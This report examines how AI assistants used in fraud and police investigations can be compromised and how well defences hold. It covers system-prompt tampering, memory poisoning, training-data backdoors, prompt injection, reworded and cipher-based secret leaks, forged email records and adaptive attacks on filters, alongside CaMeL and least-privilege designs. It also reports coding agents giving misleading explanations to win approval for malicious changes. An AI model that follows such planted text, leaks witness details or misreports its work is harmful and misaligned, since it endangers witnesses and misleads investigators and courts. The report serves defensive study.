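| What the attacker changes | Access needed | Cases affected | How to find the change | How to undo it |
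|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Permission to edit stored prompts, through a software flaw or a stolen login | All that use the prompt after the change | Compare it with an approved copy | Restore the approved copy |
| Memory | A message or web page the assistant reads, or a link the user clicks | Later sessions that retrieve the note | Read the saved notes and check their sources | Delete the note and any others based on it |
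| Training data | Text that the developer collects, or an organisation's own training examples | All that use the model, when the trigger appears | Very difficult without knowing the trigger | Replace or retrain the model |

Companies have to keep the approved copy of a system prompt somewhere an intruder cannot edit. A copy in the same database as the original would have been of little use to McKinsey. Companies also need to know when the prompt changed, because they will have to re-examine the answers the assistant gave after that.

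Checking a memory takes more judgement. Microsoft advises users to review their assistant's saved memories and delete any they do not recognise, and suggests that security teams search for links containing words such as "remember" and "trusted source". These checks should find many of the buttons, but would probably miss a false note that internal audit had cleared the haulier, because it looks like something an investigator might have saved himself. To find out that it was false, he would have to go back to the email it came from or ask internal audit.

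If an attacker altered the company's copy of a model after the developer released it, the company could detect the change by comparing the copy's hash with the developer's. This check would not detect a backdoor that came from poisoned training text, because the developer's own file would contain the backdoor too and the hashes would match.

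## What a compromised assistant does to an investigation

The published accounts of the AI assistants that police use show which records an outsider could reach by taking one over, though none describes this happening. Earlier breaches, which did not involve AI assistants, show what outsiders can do with such records.

### What police assistants can reach

Max Dorsey, the sheriff of largely rural Chester County in South Carolina, has used the AI assistant TimePilot in a conspiracy case. He types a phrase, and TimePilot returns information from the evidence his team has loaded. The Record's *Law enforcement is using AI to synthesize evidence* reports that at least a dozen American agencies use TimePilot. Most are rural, and the only large one is the district attorney's office in New Orleans.

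Tranquility AI claims investigators can load phone extractions, body camera and doorbell footage, payment app records, prison calls and social media posts into its product, TimePilot. Officials told The Record that it also accepts tower dumps, which list every device that connected to a phone mast during a set period. Most of those devices will belong to people who have nothing to do with the case.

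Several other companies sell similar products, and the details here are the vendors' own claims. Axios' *What AI means for the future of policing* reports that Longeye's assistant searches jail calls, interviews and police footage, and that the company was testing it with 12 agencies, including one in Akron, Ohio. Truleo claims that hundreds of police departments have signed up for its version. NDTV's *How Law Enforcement Is Using AI To Solve Crimes* reports that Exterro says the FBI used its platform in the 48 hours between an attempt on President Trump's life and the criminal charges, but that confidentiality agreements prevent the company from explaining how.

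Cellebrite's Guardian Investigate stores data from seized phones on a central cloud platform, where several agencies can work on the same case. It also has AI agents that search the public internet for the owner of a phone number or email address, according to Computer Weekly's *AI tools offer ‘near-real-time’ analysis of data from seized mobile phones*. A suspect and his friends can still edit their public profiles after the police seize his phone, even though he can no longer change the text on it.

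### What exposed case records have cost

In August 2025, the US federal courts acknowledged sophisticated and persistent attacks on the system that lawyers use to file case documents. In *Cybersecurity Measures Strengthened in Light of Attacks on Judiciary's Case Management System* (2025), the courts said that most filings are public but some are sealed. The statement does not disclose what the attackers took.

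The US federal court filing system holds sealed indictments and arrest warrants, according to *US federal court filing system breached in sweeping cyberattack, Politico reports* (Misra and Satter, 2025). A leaked indictment could warn a suspect to flee before being arrested. Bloomberg Government's *Foreign Actor's Hack of Court System Risks Law Enforcement Data* (2025) reports that a foreign adversary reached sealed records in at least three federal circuits (regional groups of courts), including some from espionage and money laundering cases. Legal experts said the breach could expose people cooperating with investigators, though none of these accounts reports that anyone was harmed.

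The courts partly went back to paper. A federal court in southern Florida ordered lawyers to file sealed criminal documents as hard copies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Foreign Hackers Said to Access Sealed National Security Cases* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Restricts Access to Sealed Records After Cyber Hack* (2025) reports that by late September, more than 20 courts had announced that nobody would be able to view sealed documents electronically through the system.

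The courts are also replacing the system, at an estimated cost of $700 million to $800 million over six years. Legal Newsline's *Federal judiciary approves fee hike for PACER users* reports that security concerns made the courts speed up the work. The attacks account for only part of the cost, because the courts would have needed new software anyway.

Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that US officials link to Chinese intelligence, got into the networks of American telephone companies. These companies carry out court-ordered wiretaps, so their records can reveal whom the authorities are monitoring. In a joint statement in November 2024, the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, confirmed that hackers linked to China had copied some of the information investigators had requested under court orders. The statement doesn't name the group or make clear whether the copied information included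 live wiretaps. Even a list of monitored telephone numbers could show a foreign intelligence service which of its agents the FBI had noticed.

In February 2026, the FBI noticed suspicious activity on one of its systems. The system held personal details of people under investigation and the results of pen registers, which log the numbers a phone line dials (Associated Press, *FBI investigating ‘suspicious’ cyber activity on system holding sensitive surveillance information*, 2026). Reid, Lyngaas and colleagues could not establish whether Salt Typhoon was involved (*FBI investigating ‘suspicious’ cyber activities on critical surveillance network*, 2026). In November, President Trump acknowledged a hack of a crime database police nationwide use to track wanted people. Its extent was still unclear when DiMolfetta reported on it in *Trump acknowledges FBI crime database hack as scope remains unclear*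 (2026).

The worst reported harm came from a drug cartel. In 2018, while the FBI was working on the case of the cartel leader known as El Chapo, someone connected to the cartel told an FBI agent that it had hired a hacker. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* (2025), the hacker watched people going in and out of the US embassy in Mexico City and picked out an FBI official who worked there. He used the official's mobile number to get his call records and the phone's location, and followed him through the city's cameras to see whom he met. The FBI's case agent said the cartel used this information to intimidate potential sources and witnesses, and killed some of them.

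This account depends largely on an informant and one agent, and the audit doesn't give the number of victims. The hacker apparently never saw a case file. He had to use calls and camera footage to work out who might be talking to the FBI. The case folder that an assistant searches may already contain those names.

### Forty days of altered instructions

A compromised assistant can leak information that endangers a witness within hours, or produce a false finding that goes unnoticed for weeks while other work comes to depend on it. Suppose the manufacturer takes its complaint about the haulier to the police, and a fraud unit gives the 5,000 emails to its own AI assistant on day 1. On day 60, the unit learns that somebody added a line to the assistant's system prompt on day 20. The line states that all correspondence with the accounts department is legally privileged, meaning the police may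 not read it, and instructs the assistant to leave it out without comment.

The line hides the accountant's objection to the haulier's invoices. It also hides an email that could help the purchasing manager's defence, in which he asks the accounts department to query the haulier's prices.

The unit should first save a copy of the altered system, because the edit is evidence of a crime. Then it can restore the approved prompt, replace the access tokens and check the assistant's memory for anything saved since the change.

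The unit also has to decide how far back to go. The database dates the edit to day 20, but an intruder who could change the prompt might have been able to change that date too. If the unit keeps weekly copies of the prompt on a separate machine, and the copy from day 14 is the last clean one, it should treat everything after day 14 as suspect. Without such copies, it would have to start again from day 1.

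Every answer from this period is suspect because the system prompt is part of the context for all of them. If the haulier had planted an email instead, the unit could limit its review to the answers that had that email in their context and to any later work based on those answers. The table shows what the unit should do with different kinds of output.

| What the assistant produced | What the unit should do | Records it needs |
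|---|---|---|
| A statement that cites an email | Open the email and check it | The citation and the original email |
| An answer that nobody objected | Search the emails again | The question and a list of the emails in the context |
| A summary or timeline | Redo it from the original emails | The summary and every document that used it |
| Part of a warrant application | Check each claim and correct any error with the judge | All drafts, including the officer's changes |
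| A note in the assistant's memory | Delete it and review later answers that used it | The dates on which the assistant saved and retrieved it |

The unit should start by rechecking the answers in which the assistant reported finding nothing. A detective can check a claim that the finance director approved an invoice by opening one email, but has to search all the emails again to check that nobody objected.

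Knowing the exact wording of the edit makes this easier. Suppose ordinary mail software finds 400 emails to or from the accounts department, few enough for detectives to read in a few days. The assistant may also have applied the rule too broadly, for instance to emails that only mention the department. If detectives read a random 300 of the other 4,600 emails and find none that the assistant wrongly left out, it could still have wrongly left out about 1 per cent of the 4,600, or 46 emails. One of those could decide the case, so the unit should also search all the emails for the names and invoice numbers that matter most.

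Repeating the questions with the approved prompt would help, but a model can vary its answers even when nobody has tampered with it. The unit should therefore run each important question several times with both the approved prompt and the edited one. If the accountant's objection appears only with the approved prompt, the edit probably caused the assistant to omit it. If both prompts produce the same answer, that answer could still be wrong.

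Some of the damage is permanent. The haulier's invoices may list deliveries that never happened, and the manufacturer's loading bay may have a camera that overwrites its footage after 30 days. If the detectives did not request the footage on day 25 because the assistant reported no dispute about the invoices, the footage will be gone by day 60. Interviewing a witness again also won't undo the effect of having told her that nobody else complained.

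### Whom the unit has to tell

Anyone who could edit the prompt may also have been able to read the case files, so the unit should warn the whistleblower and other vulnerable witnesses first. It also needs to tell the security team, the assistant's vendor and any other agency that uses the same prompt or platform. It needs to tell the prosecutor before the prosecutor takes another step in the case, and to tell any judge who relied on a tainted statement, for example to approve a search. The prosecutor then has to consider what to disclose to the defence. Other duties depend on the country and the agency. For example, a US federal agency has to notify Congress within seven days of deciding that a breach is a "major incident" (Thomas, 2026, *FBI Warns Congress*).

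Forensic Focus' *Managing GenAI Risk In Police Investigations* advises a police force that finds a serious error to pause the AI tool, document the problem, notify its lawyers and fix the fault before resuming. It also recommends saving prompts, drafts and outputs with the time, the case number and the user's identity. If an investigator uses a chatbot without logging in, those records may disappear when the session ends. The fraud unit also has to save the system prompt and the passages the assistant retrieved. Without these, the records would show what the detective asked but not why the assistant gave a false answer.

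### Drafts and final reports

Police forces also use AI to write reports. San Francisco's police have been testing Draft One, a tool from the police equipment company Axon, to draft reports on less serious cases, according to Axios. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* describes an incident in Utah in which a film was playing in the background while a police officer recorded an encounter. An AI tool reportedly then wrote that the officer had turned into a frog.

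The frog error was accidental, but it shows that words spoken near an officer's camera can end up in the report as fact. A suspect who knew about the tool could try this deliberately, perhaps by announcing that the officer had searched the car and found nothing. That false statement would be much harder to notice than the mention of a frog.

If the police keep only the final report, nobody can tell whether the AI or the officer wrote a false sentence in it. Police1's *AI in Policing* (2026), a press release sponsored by the vendor Rev, claims that most tools do not let the defence compare the AI's draft with the report the officer filed. Without that comparison, even the fraud unit's careful log of the assistant's answers would not show whether a detective corrected a false summary on day 30 or copied it into a warrant application and deleted the one phrase that expressed doubt.

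### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated result too much and to look less carefully for evidence that it is wrong. It makes human review a weaker safeguard than it seems, because the reviewer may assume from the start that the assistant is right.

According to the Federation of American Scientists, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University put false statements, omissions and events in the wrong order into prewritten police reports, then asked experienced officers to correct the reports. The officers missed many of the errors, including, in one report, a false statement that the suspect was holding a knife when police encountered him. That error could matter a great deal in court.

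This was a university exercise, and nobody had trained the officers to edit AI-written text. The account gives no error rates and describes no comparison group, such as officers who believed a colleague had written the reports. The result therefore does not show how much trust in a machine contributed, but it does show that experienced officers overlook serious errors in text they did not write, which would be a problem for the fraud unit whatever the cause.

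Omissions are probably even harder to catch than false statements. Dorsey says he checks TimePilot's information against the source evidence before relying on it. This would expose an invented quotation or a misread date, but not something TimePilot left out. Ian Adams, a former police officer who studies AI in policing at the University of South Carolina, calls this the "quiet structural problem of omission".

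One of Axon's products inserts errors into drafts to test whether officers correct them. The Federation of American Scientists points out that these errors may be unlike the ones AI makes. They may also be unlike the ones an attacker would choose. A unit could instead give its detectives summaries that leave out a document it knows to be important, to test whether they search beyond the summary.

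### How a defence lawyer could challenge the evidence

The defence first has to find out that the police used an assistant. Experts told The Record that judges and juries may not hear about it. The US Supreme Court's decision in *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) requires prosecutors to disclose evidence that could help show the defendant's innocence or cast doubt on a witness. The purchasing manager's email to the accounts department would be an obvious example. His lawyer would probably argue that prosecutors must also disclose the tampering with the system prompt, because it casts doubt on detectives who testify that they reviewed all the correspondence.

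A prosecutor can't disclose an email that the assistant hid and nobody read. Jumana Musa of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers fears that such failures will become more common and harder to detect. She gives the example of an investigator who asks an assistant to find a gun, a red sweatshirt and a blue car. The assistant may find all three but miss the evidence that points to someone else. Even an assistant that nobody has tampered with can leave the prosecution with an incomplete file this way.

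Guillaume Delepine, Longeye's chief executive, tells police to use the chatbot to find the important moment in the evidence, then bring that moment to court instead of the chatbot. This approach meets many challenges well. If an email from the haulier offers the purchasing manager a bribe, the court can examine the email itself, and the assistant's reliability hardly matters. But the approach doesn't address an objection about missing evidence. A defence lawyer would therefore do better to ask what the assistant rejected, request its logs and every version of its system prompt, and have an independent expert repeat the search. A vendor may resist on the grounds that its methods are trade secrets, which Musa considers unacceptable in criminal justice.

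Pfefferkorn thought a challenge to Cellebrite's software would need evidence of actual corruption, and the fraud unit's records would supply evidence of that kind. If the unit kept fewer records to avoid such a challenge, it couldn't prove that the edit was made after day 14, and the defence could question everything the assistant had done. Forensic Focus also warns that police who don't preserve prompts and drafts may be unable to use the resulting evidence.

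The lawyer can question the officer as well. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, told local police they would not accept reports written with AI. Their memo describes an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who was never at the scene. An officer who swears that such a report is accurate has made a false statement, and defence lawyers can raise it whenever that officer testifies later. An attacker could damage a detective's other cases by inserting a single error, even if it doesn't affect the current case.

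### Unread evidence and human weaknesses

These risks have to be compared with what happens without an assistant. Delepine says about 70 per cent of investigators don't have time to review all the digital evidence they collect. He sells a product that promises to solve this problem, but police also describe the problem. Dorsey says it isn't unusual to find a phone with a terabyte of data, which is hard for one person to search properly. McCord Larsen, a prosecutor in rural Idaho with thousands of pictures and pages and hours of video to search, told The Record that one answer from TimePilot saved him hours.

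Some of the evidence that nobody reads would clear an innocent person. Defence lawyers often have even less time than prosecutors, and one public defender's office is trying out an assistant made by Allometric. An assistant that finds nine out of ten important emails is better than a detective who has time to open only one in ten, as long as the unit knows the assistant can miss things. In the invented case, the detectives would have been better off knowing nobody had read the accounts department's emails than believing the assistant had checked them.

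The time these products save, once people have checked the results, is less certain. Tranquility claims that TimePilot can do the work of ten investigators. Adams is optimistic about such tools, but argues that police never get the full savings promised because they can't safely skip the checking. *Landscape Study of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the Criminal Justice System* (Smith, Shute and colleagues, 2025), funded by the Justice Department's research agency, found little evidence for or against the benefits that vendors promise. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the most rigorous study of AI-written police reports found that they saved no time. But using AI to search a terabyte of evidence is a different task and may well save more.

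People are also vulnerable. The haulier could bribe or deceive a detective. In 2023, an FBI agent who was struggling with the bureau's complex rules for handling digital evidence accidentally left a server in New York exposed. A hacker got in and looked through files from the investigation of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, according to Reuters' *Foreign hacker compromised Epstein files held by FBI in 2023* (2026).

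However, a bribed detective can spoil only the cases he can reach, and he risks prison. An edited system prompt could affect every case that the fraud unit gives its assistant, even if all the detectives are honest. If the unit has kept the right records, it can read the altered instruction, find the answers that depended on it and ask the questions again. This would be harder with a bribed detective, who is unlikely to have recorded which emails he ignored.

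## How well the defences hold

Prompt injection may never go away completely, as David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued in December 2025. The same month, OpenAI wrote in a post about its Atlas browser that the problem, much like scams on the web, is unlikely ever to be fully solved. A company that gives an assistant investigative access therefore needs to know how often each defence fails and what an attacker gains when it does. The company can choose a model trained to resist prompt injection, filter what the model reads, keep untrusted text away from the part of the system that makes decisions, or limit what the assistant may do.

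### Models trained to resist

Developers train a model on examples of planted instructions in emails, web pages and tool results, and reward it for carrying on with the user's task. This now works well against known attacks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on office tasks such as handling email, making payments and booking travel, with 949 attacks on each model. With no other defence in place, none succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 1.5 per cent succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Two older models did worse, with 36.1 per cent of attacks succeeding against GPT-4.1 and 24.6 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

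A low attack success rate does not always mean that a model resisted. Only 2.1 per cent of attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but this small model completed just 28 per cent of its ordinary tasks, so it may have been too weak to carry out the attacks. Fable 5 sometimes refused harmless tasks even when there was no attack. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that it associated the test environment with attacks, in which case it might behave differently in a real office. They count 52 refusals in 97 harmless tasks but also say that it completed 69 per cent of those tasks, and the two figures are hard to reconcile.

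The attacks also came from a fixed, public collection, whereas a real attacker can rewrite one that fails. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences with methods that adapted to each one. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In one method, a language model repeatedly revised an attack, and a program kept the versions that came closest to working. Meta-SecAlign, the hardened model that leaked a customer's details in the SecPO tests, had let through 2 per cent of a fixed set of attacks, but this method succeeded against it 96 per cent of the time.

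GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 came out after that study and may withstand such a search better. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's result of zero does not prove it is immune. They cite a large exercise in which adaptive attackers had some success against every leading model they tried.

### Filters

Companies like filters because they can add one without changing the model. Four of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked were filters that inspect text before the model reads it. Their adaptive search beat three of them more than 90 per cent of the time and the fourth 71 per cent of the time. Many of the successful attacks read like routine office procedure, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also stop a lot of ordinary mail.

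The other defences did little better. One marks the untrusted text, and another repeats the user's request after it. These had let through as little as 1 per cent of the fixed attacks, but the search got past both more than 95 per cent of the time. A third defence runs the model again on a harmless task and raises an alarm if it makes the same tool calls as in the real task. An attacker who knew the design got past it in 95 per cent of attempts by making the planted instructions apply only during the real task.

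Nasr and colleagues gave their automated search a lot of help. It received each filter's confidence score after every attempt and could use plenty of computing power, whereas the haulier sends an email and hears nothing back. But the more than 500 participants in a contest the researchers held had much less feedback, and between them they still broke every defence they faced. In a smaller comparison, the automated search succeeded in 69 per cent of scenarios and the participants collectively in all of them. The researchers still consider filters worth having, because they stop careless attackers.

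An attacker may not need a search program. In *The Framing Gap* (August 2026), Rahman and Kim gave models an invented secret, told them to protect it, and asked them to summarise a web page containing planted text. Ten kinds of openly worded attack never worked on GPT-4o. The researchers then tried seven rewordings of the same request, such as presenting the secret as a technical field that the outgoing message had to include. Two of the seven worked every time.

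Removing the order to protect the secret made little difference, so the rewordings were probably not overcoming a refusal. The model seems to have treated the leak as a routine part of the job. The attack failed when the planted text called the secret a password or key, which suggests that the model reacted more to suspicious words in the page than to its own instructions.

A second model, used only to look for instructions to disclose or transmit a secret, caught all 80 reworded attacks it checked and raised no false alarms on clean pages. This is a better result than the work of Nasr and colleagues would suggest, but the researchers had told the model exactly what to look for, and nobody designed the attacks to fool it too.

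Filters on outgoing text did worse. One filter searched for the secret but failed when the model wrote it backwards. An improved version could undo several such disguises, but it always missed the secret when the model used a simple letter-substitution cipher. The haulier could likewise use the planted text to request a witness's name in code.

GPT-4o is an old model, and the other five that Rahman and Kim tested were small. When they tried their pages on the ChatGPT product, it did not leak the secret in any of 48 attempts. They could not tell whether this was due to a newer model, a filter or something else, and 48 attempts are too few to rule out a leak rate as high as 7 per cent.

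### What repeated attempts add up to

An outsider needs only one successful attempt to get the whistleblower's name. If each attempt has an 11.8 per cent chance of success, and the result of one does not affect the others, the chance that all ten fail is 0.882^10, or about 28.5 per cent. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore just over 71 per cent.

The 11.8 per cent is the average Pandey and Bhujang measured under their best defence for log entries. They counted misleading answers, not leaks, so it is only an example here of a rate that sounds fairly safe. Even at the 1.5 per cent measured for Claude Fable 5, there would be a 78 per cent chance that at least one of a hundred independent attempts succeeded.

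Hiding something can be much harder. If an intruder leaves five incriminating log entries and any one of them would alert the analyst, the assistant has to mislabel all five. With no defence, false claims of authority succeeded 68 per cent of the time per entry, so the assistant would mislabel all five about 15 per cent of the time. Putting tags around untrusted fields reduced the rate per entry to 15 per cent, and the assistant would then mislabel all five about once in 13,000 tries. An imperfect defence can therefore protect a finding that rests on many records, but it protects much less when the finding depends on one, such as the accountant's only email objecting to the invoices.

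Real attempts are rarely independent. Pandey and Bhujang used a setting that makes a model's answers nearly repeatable, so sending the same text ten times would help an attacker little. For the same reason, a text that hides one log entry may well hide five similar ones. If attempts always succeeded or failed together, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed only 11.8 per cent of the time, and one who tried to hide five entries would hide them all 68 per cent of the time.

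An attacker does better by varying the wording. Rahman and Kim wrote five versions of one attack on GPT-4o, and the versions' success rates ranged from zero to 100 per cent, with an average of 52 per cent. The chance that at least one works is 82 per cent for two versions picked at random and 96 per cent for three. If each attempt independently had a 52 per cent chance of success, those figures would be only 77 and 89 per cent.

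Repetition also gives the defender more chances to notice an attack. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that Meta's filter Llama Prompt Guard 2 detected 326 of 935 ordinary injections, or 35 per cent. That is a poor rate for blocking attacks, but if the haulier sent ten such emails and the filter had an independent 35 per cent chance of detecting each, it would have a nearly 99 per cent chance of flagging at least one. The investigator would then know that someone was attacking the assistant, provided the filter alerted a person and did not just delete the email.

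### When a strict answer format helps

Restricting the form of the assistant's answers stopped nearly all the attacks in Nakajima's test of an incident-response agent. In Pandey and Bhujang's log tests, it was the best defence on average but did worse than tags alone when false claims of authority targeted the labels.

Part of the explanation may be what each attacker asked for. Nakajima's planted text told the agent to reply with a set sentence saying it had found no threat. The strict format had no place for that sentence, so the agent could not obey both the analyst and the attacker. In the log tests, the attacker asked for the label "benign", which was one of the permitted answers.

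Pandey and Bhujang found that forged structure corrupted 75 per cent of summaries when the log fields had tags, and 38 per cent when the model also had to choose a prewritten sentence. This restriction gives the model fewer ways to play down an attack, but it can still choose the wrong sentence because it reads the planted text first.

Nakajima's strict request also gave the agent extra help, so the format may explain only part of the result. A fairer test would have the planted text ask for a verdict of "harmless" in the required format. A security team has reason to use strict formats, but until someone runs that test, it has little basis for expecting results as good as Nakajima's.

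### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

Training and filtering both depend on a model recognising an attack. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is meant to work even when no model recognises the attack. It builds on Willison's idea of using two models and letting only one of them see untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL adds a record of where each piece of data came from and who may read it.

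Suppose the investigator in the fraud inquiry asks the assistant to find out who approved the trucking firm's invoices and send a summary to the head of legal. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

1. The first model, the planner, receives the request and a description of the tools, but no emails. It writes a short program to search the mailboxes for the firm's name, extract the approver from each email, look up the payments, and send a summary to the head of legal.
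2. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores the emails where the planner cannot see them.
3. When the program needs information from an email, the interpreter gives the email to a second model, the reader. The reader can return a name or a summary, but it has no tools.
4. The interpreter labels every piece of data with its source and its permitted readers. A summary that draws on the haulier's email and the finance director's mail carries the labels of both.
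5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against rules that the company wrote in advance, and either allows the call or refuses it.

If the haulier's email contains an instruction to send him the witness list, only the reader processes it, and the reader cannot send anything. The planner has already fixed the steps, so the email cannot add one. The rules in the last step cover subtler attacks, where planted text changes the details of a legitimate step. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives the example of an altered recipient. If the program looked up the head of legal's address in an email and found the haulier's instead, the interpreter would block the summary from being sent there.

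The summary can still be false. A planted line could cause the reader to name the finance director as the approver, and the program would deliver that answer as planned. Planted text can also influence which of the planned steps the assistant takes. For example, a program might collect the details of any objection and otherwise report that there was none. Planted text could cause the reader to miss an objection, and the program would then report that there was none. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. It doesn't break CaMeL's guarantee, which covers only the set of possible steps.

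CaMeL also makes an assistant less useful. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 112 professional tasks and found that CaMeL lowered the share completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The planner has to write its program before it reads any data, so the form of the data must be known in advance. An investigator may lose more than these averages, because the contents of one email often determine what to look for next. Rahman and Kim tested a simpler version of the same split on an easy one-step task, where the plan did not depend on the page. This version stopped all the reworded attacks and kept 90 per cent of the assistant's usefulness.

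CaMeL's protection can disappear when several assistants work together, even if each one uses it. Peters-Gill and colleagues had one assistant read a database of job applicants that contained planted text, a second summarise the result, and a third send the summary to a colleague. The first two handled the planted text safely as data. But the second put its summary into its request to the third, whose planner treated everything in that request as trusted. The third assistant then also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

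Sentry's AI agent similarly presented the attacker's advice as its own analysis. The researchers' remedy is to send the request and the data separately, so that the next planner sees only the request. In their office tests, attacks succeeded on average 12.9 per cent of the time with no protection, 0.2 per cent when each agent used CaMeL on its own, and never with the remedy. On the professional tasks, the remedy lowered completion by a further 3.2 points on average. All these attacks came from a fixed set. One of the researchers helped design CaMeL.

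### False data without orders

In July 2026, Choi and colleagues described an attack they call agent data injection, in which the attacker plants false data rather than giving the assistant orders. The data is formatted so that the model mistakes it for something the software itself recorded, such as the sender of an email.

The haulier can put anything in the body of his email, but the mail server fills in the sender. He could make the body appear to end partway through, then add a fake record of a second email in which the finance director approves the invoices. The mail software would treat all of this as the haulier's text, but the model might mistake it for two emails and tell the investigator that the finance director had given approval. If the haulier claimed in his own name that the director had approved the invoices, the investigator would know that the claim came from him.

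Nakajima also forged the end of a record, but he added a command after it. Choi and colleagues found that even the wrong punctuation could make a model treat planted text as a new record. Across six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, the planted data replaced the true answer in 31 to 43 per cent of tests with records such as emails and calendar entries.

Most defences look for orders, or for an assistant that has stopped doing what the user asked. An attack that uses false data contains no orders, and the assistant keeps doing its job, but with false information. On GPT-5.2 with no added defence, ordinary injections succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time and false data 49.1 per cent. Llama Prompt Guard 2 detected none of the 108 texts containing false data. Another model, which checked whether the assistant's actions matched the user's request, allowed 94 of the 108 attacks. It referred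 the other 14 to a person, but gave the right reason for only one.

The table compares the more successful defences with using none. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Defence added to GPT-5.2 | False data succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random codes in field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
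| Rules for each tool call (Progent) | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL, strictest version | 0% | 36.5% |

Random codes are easy to add. The software attaches a fresh code to field names such as "sender" each time and tells the model to ignore fields without it. An attacker who cannot guess the code cannot forge a convincing field. But the attack still worked when the agent had to process a whole list, because the agent counted the false item along with the real ones. The haulier could exploit this if the investigator asked for the total of all payments that the finance director had approved.

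Only the strictest version of CaMeL stopped every attack, because it tracked all the ways untrusted data could influence a result. A less strict version still let 23.1 per cent succeed, partly because a programming error lost the tracking labels. With the strictest version, the agent also failed more than half of the tasks it could otherwise complete. It might work even less well in a fraud inquiry, because almost every useful answer there depends on emails that the company cannot trust.

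Choi and colleagues did not test a simpler protection against the forged email. The assistant could give the identification number of every email it cites, and ordinary software could use it to fetch the sender and date from the mail server. The finance director's supposed approval would then either have no matching email or turn out to be part of the haulier's email.

### Permissions and human approval

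Least privilege limits what an attacker can do even if nobody detects the attack. The manufacturer can give its assistant a read-only copy of the 5,000 emails and no way to send messages or release payments. Planted text then cannot make the assistant do either, however well it is written. Narrow, short-lived tokens likewise limit what a thief who bypasses the model can do with a stolen token.

If the assistant must send data somewhere, the company can limit it to approved destinations. Rahman and Kim found that a list with a single trusted address stopped every leak they tried, including encoded ones, because blocking by address doesn't require recognising the secret. Microsoft also had a list of approved sites, but Aim Labs got past it through a Teams service that forwarded requests elsewhere. The list therefore has to exclude any destination that outsiders can use to collect or relay data.

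Meta's Rule of Two helps a company decide which permissions to withhold. It allows an unsupervised agent at most two of the three risky properties. The fraud assistant already has two because it has to read untrusted text and private data, so it should not send messages, release payments or edit records unless a person approves each action.

The company could instead have one session read the emails and another, with no access to them, send messages. This would satisfy the rule only if the haulier's text stayed out of the second session. If the first session's report went straight into the second, it could include his instructions, as happened between the agents in Peters-Gill and colleagues' test. To prevent this, a person could write the second session's request from scratch, or the software could pass the report along as data that the second model never reads.

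Human approval works best when the action itself looks wrong. An investigator asked to release the haulier's frozen payments will probably refuse, whatever reason the assistant gives. Approval works much less well when the person relies on the assistant's explanation. Choi and colleagues got three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, to act as if they had already reviewed a harmless change to a program. All three asked the user for approval before accepting the actual change, which was malicious, but their explanations made it look safe. A useful approval screen would show facts that do not come from the model, such as the true recipient and full text of an outgoing message.

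The OWASP GenAI Security Project recommends this general approach in the 2026 edition of its widely used list of AI security risks. According to Rahman and Kim, the list ranks prompt injection first and the disclosure of sensitive information second. The project advises companies to design the surrounding system so that "when the model is fooled—and it will be—nothing important breaks". OWASP is a non-profit, not a regulator, so its advice is not binding.

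Chu argues that a control in one part of an agent cannot detect an attack in another. For instance, a permission check on the mail server cannot detect a false note in the assistant's memory. A control can still limit an attack without detecting it, as read-only access does. In a survey of 116 papers, Chu sorted threats into 28 categories by the part of the agent they affect and how long they last, and found no published defence for seven of the categories. Companies may have unpublished defences.

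False findings need a different safeguard, because permissions did not prevent them in Nakajima's tests. Pandey and Bhujang recommend preventing an assistant from advising no action unless software can check the evidence for that advice. In the fraud inquiry, ordinary search software could list every email that mentions the trucking firm and mark the ones the assistant did not cite. If the accountant's objection names the firm, the investigator could find it on that list even if the assistant had left it out.
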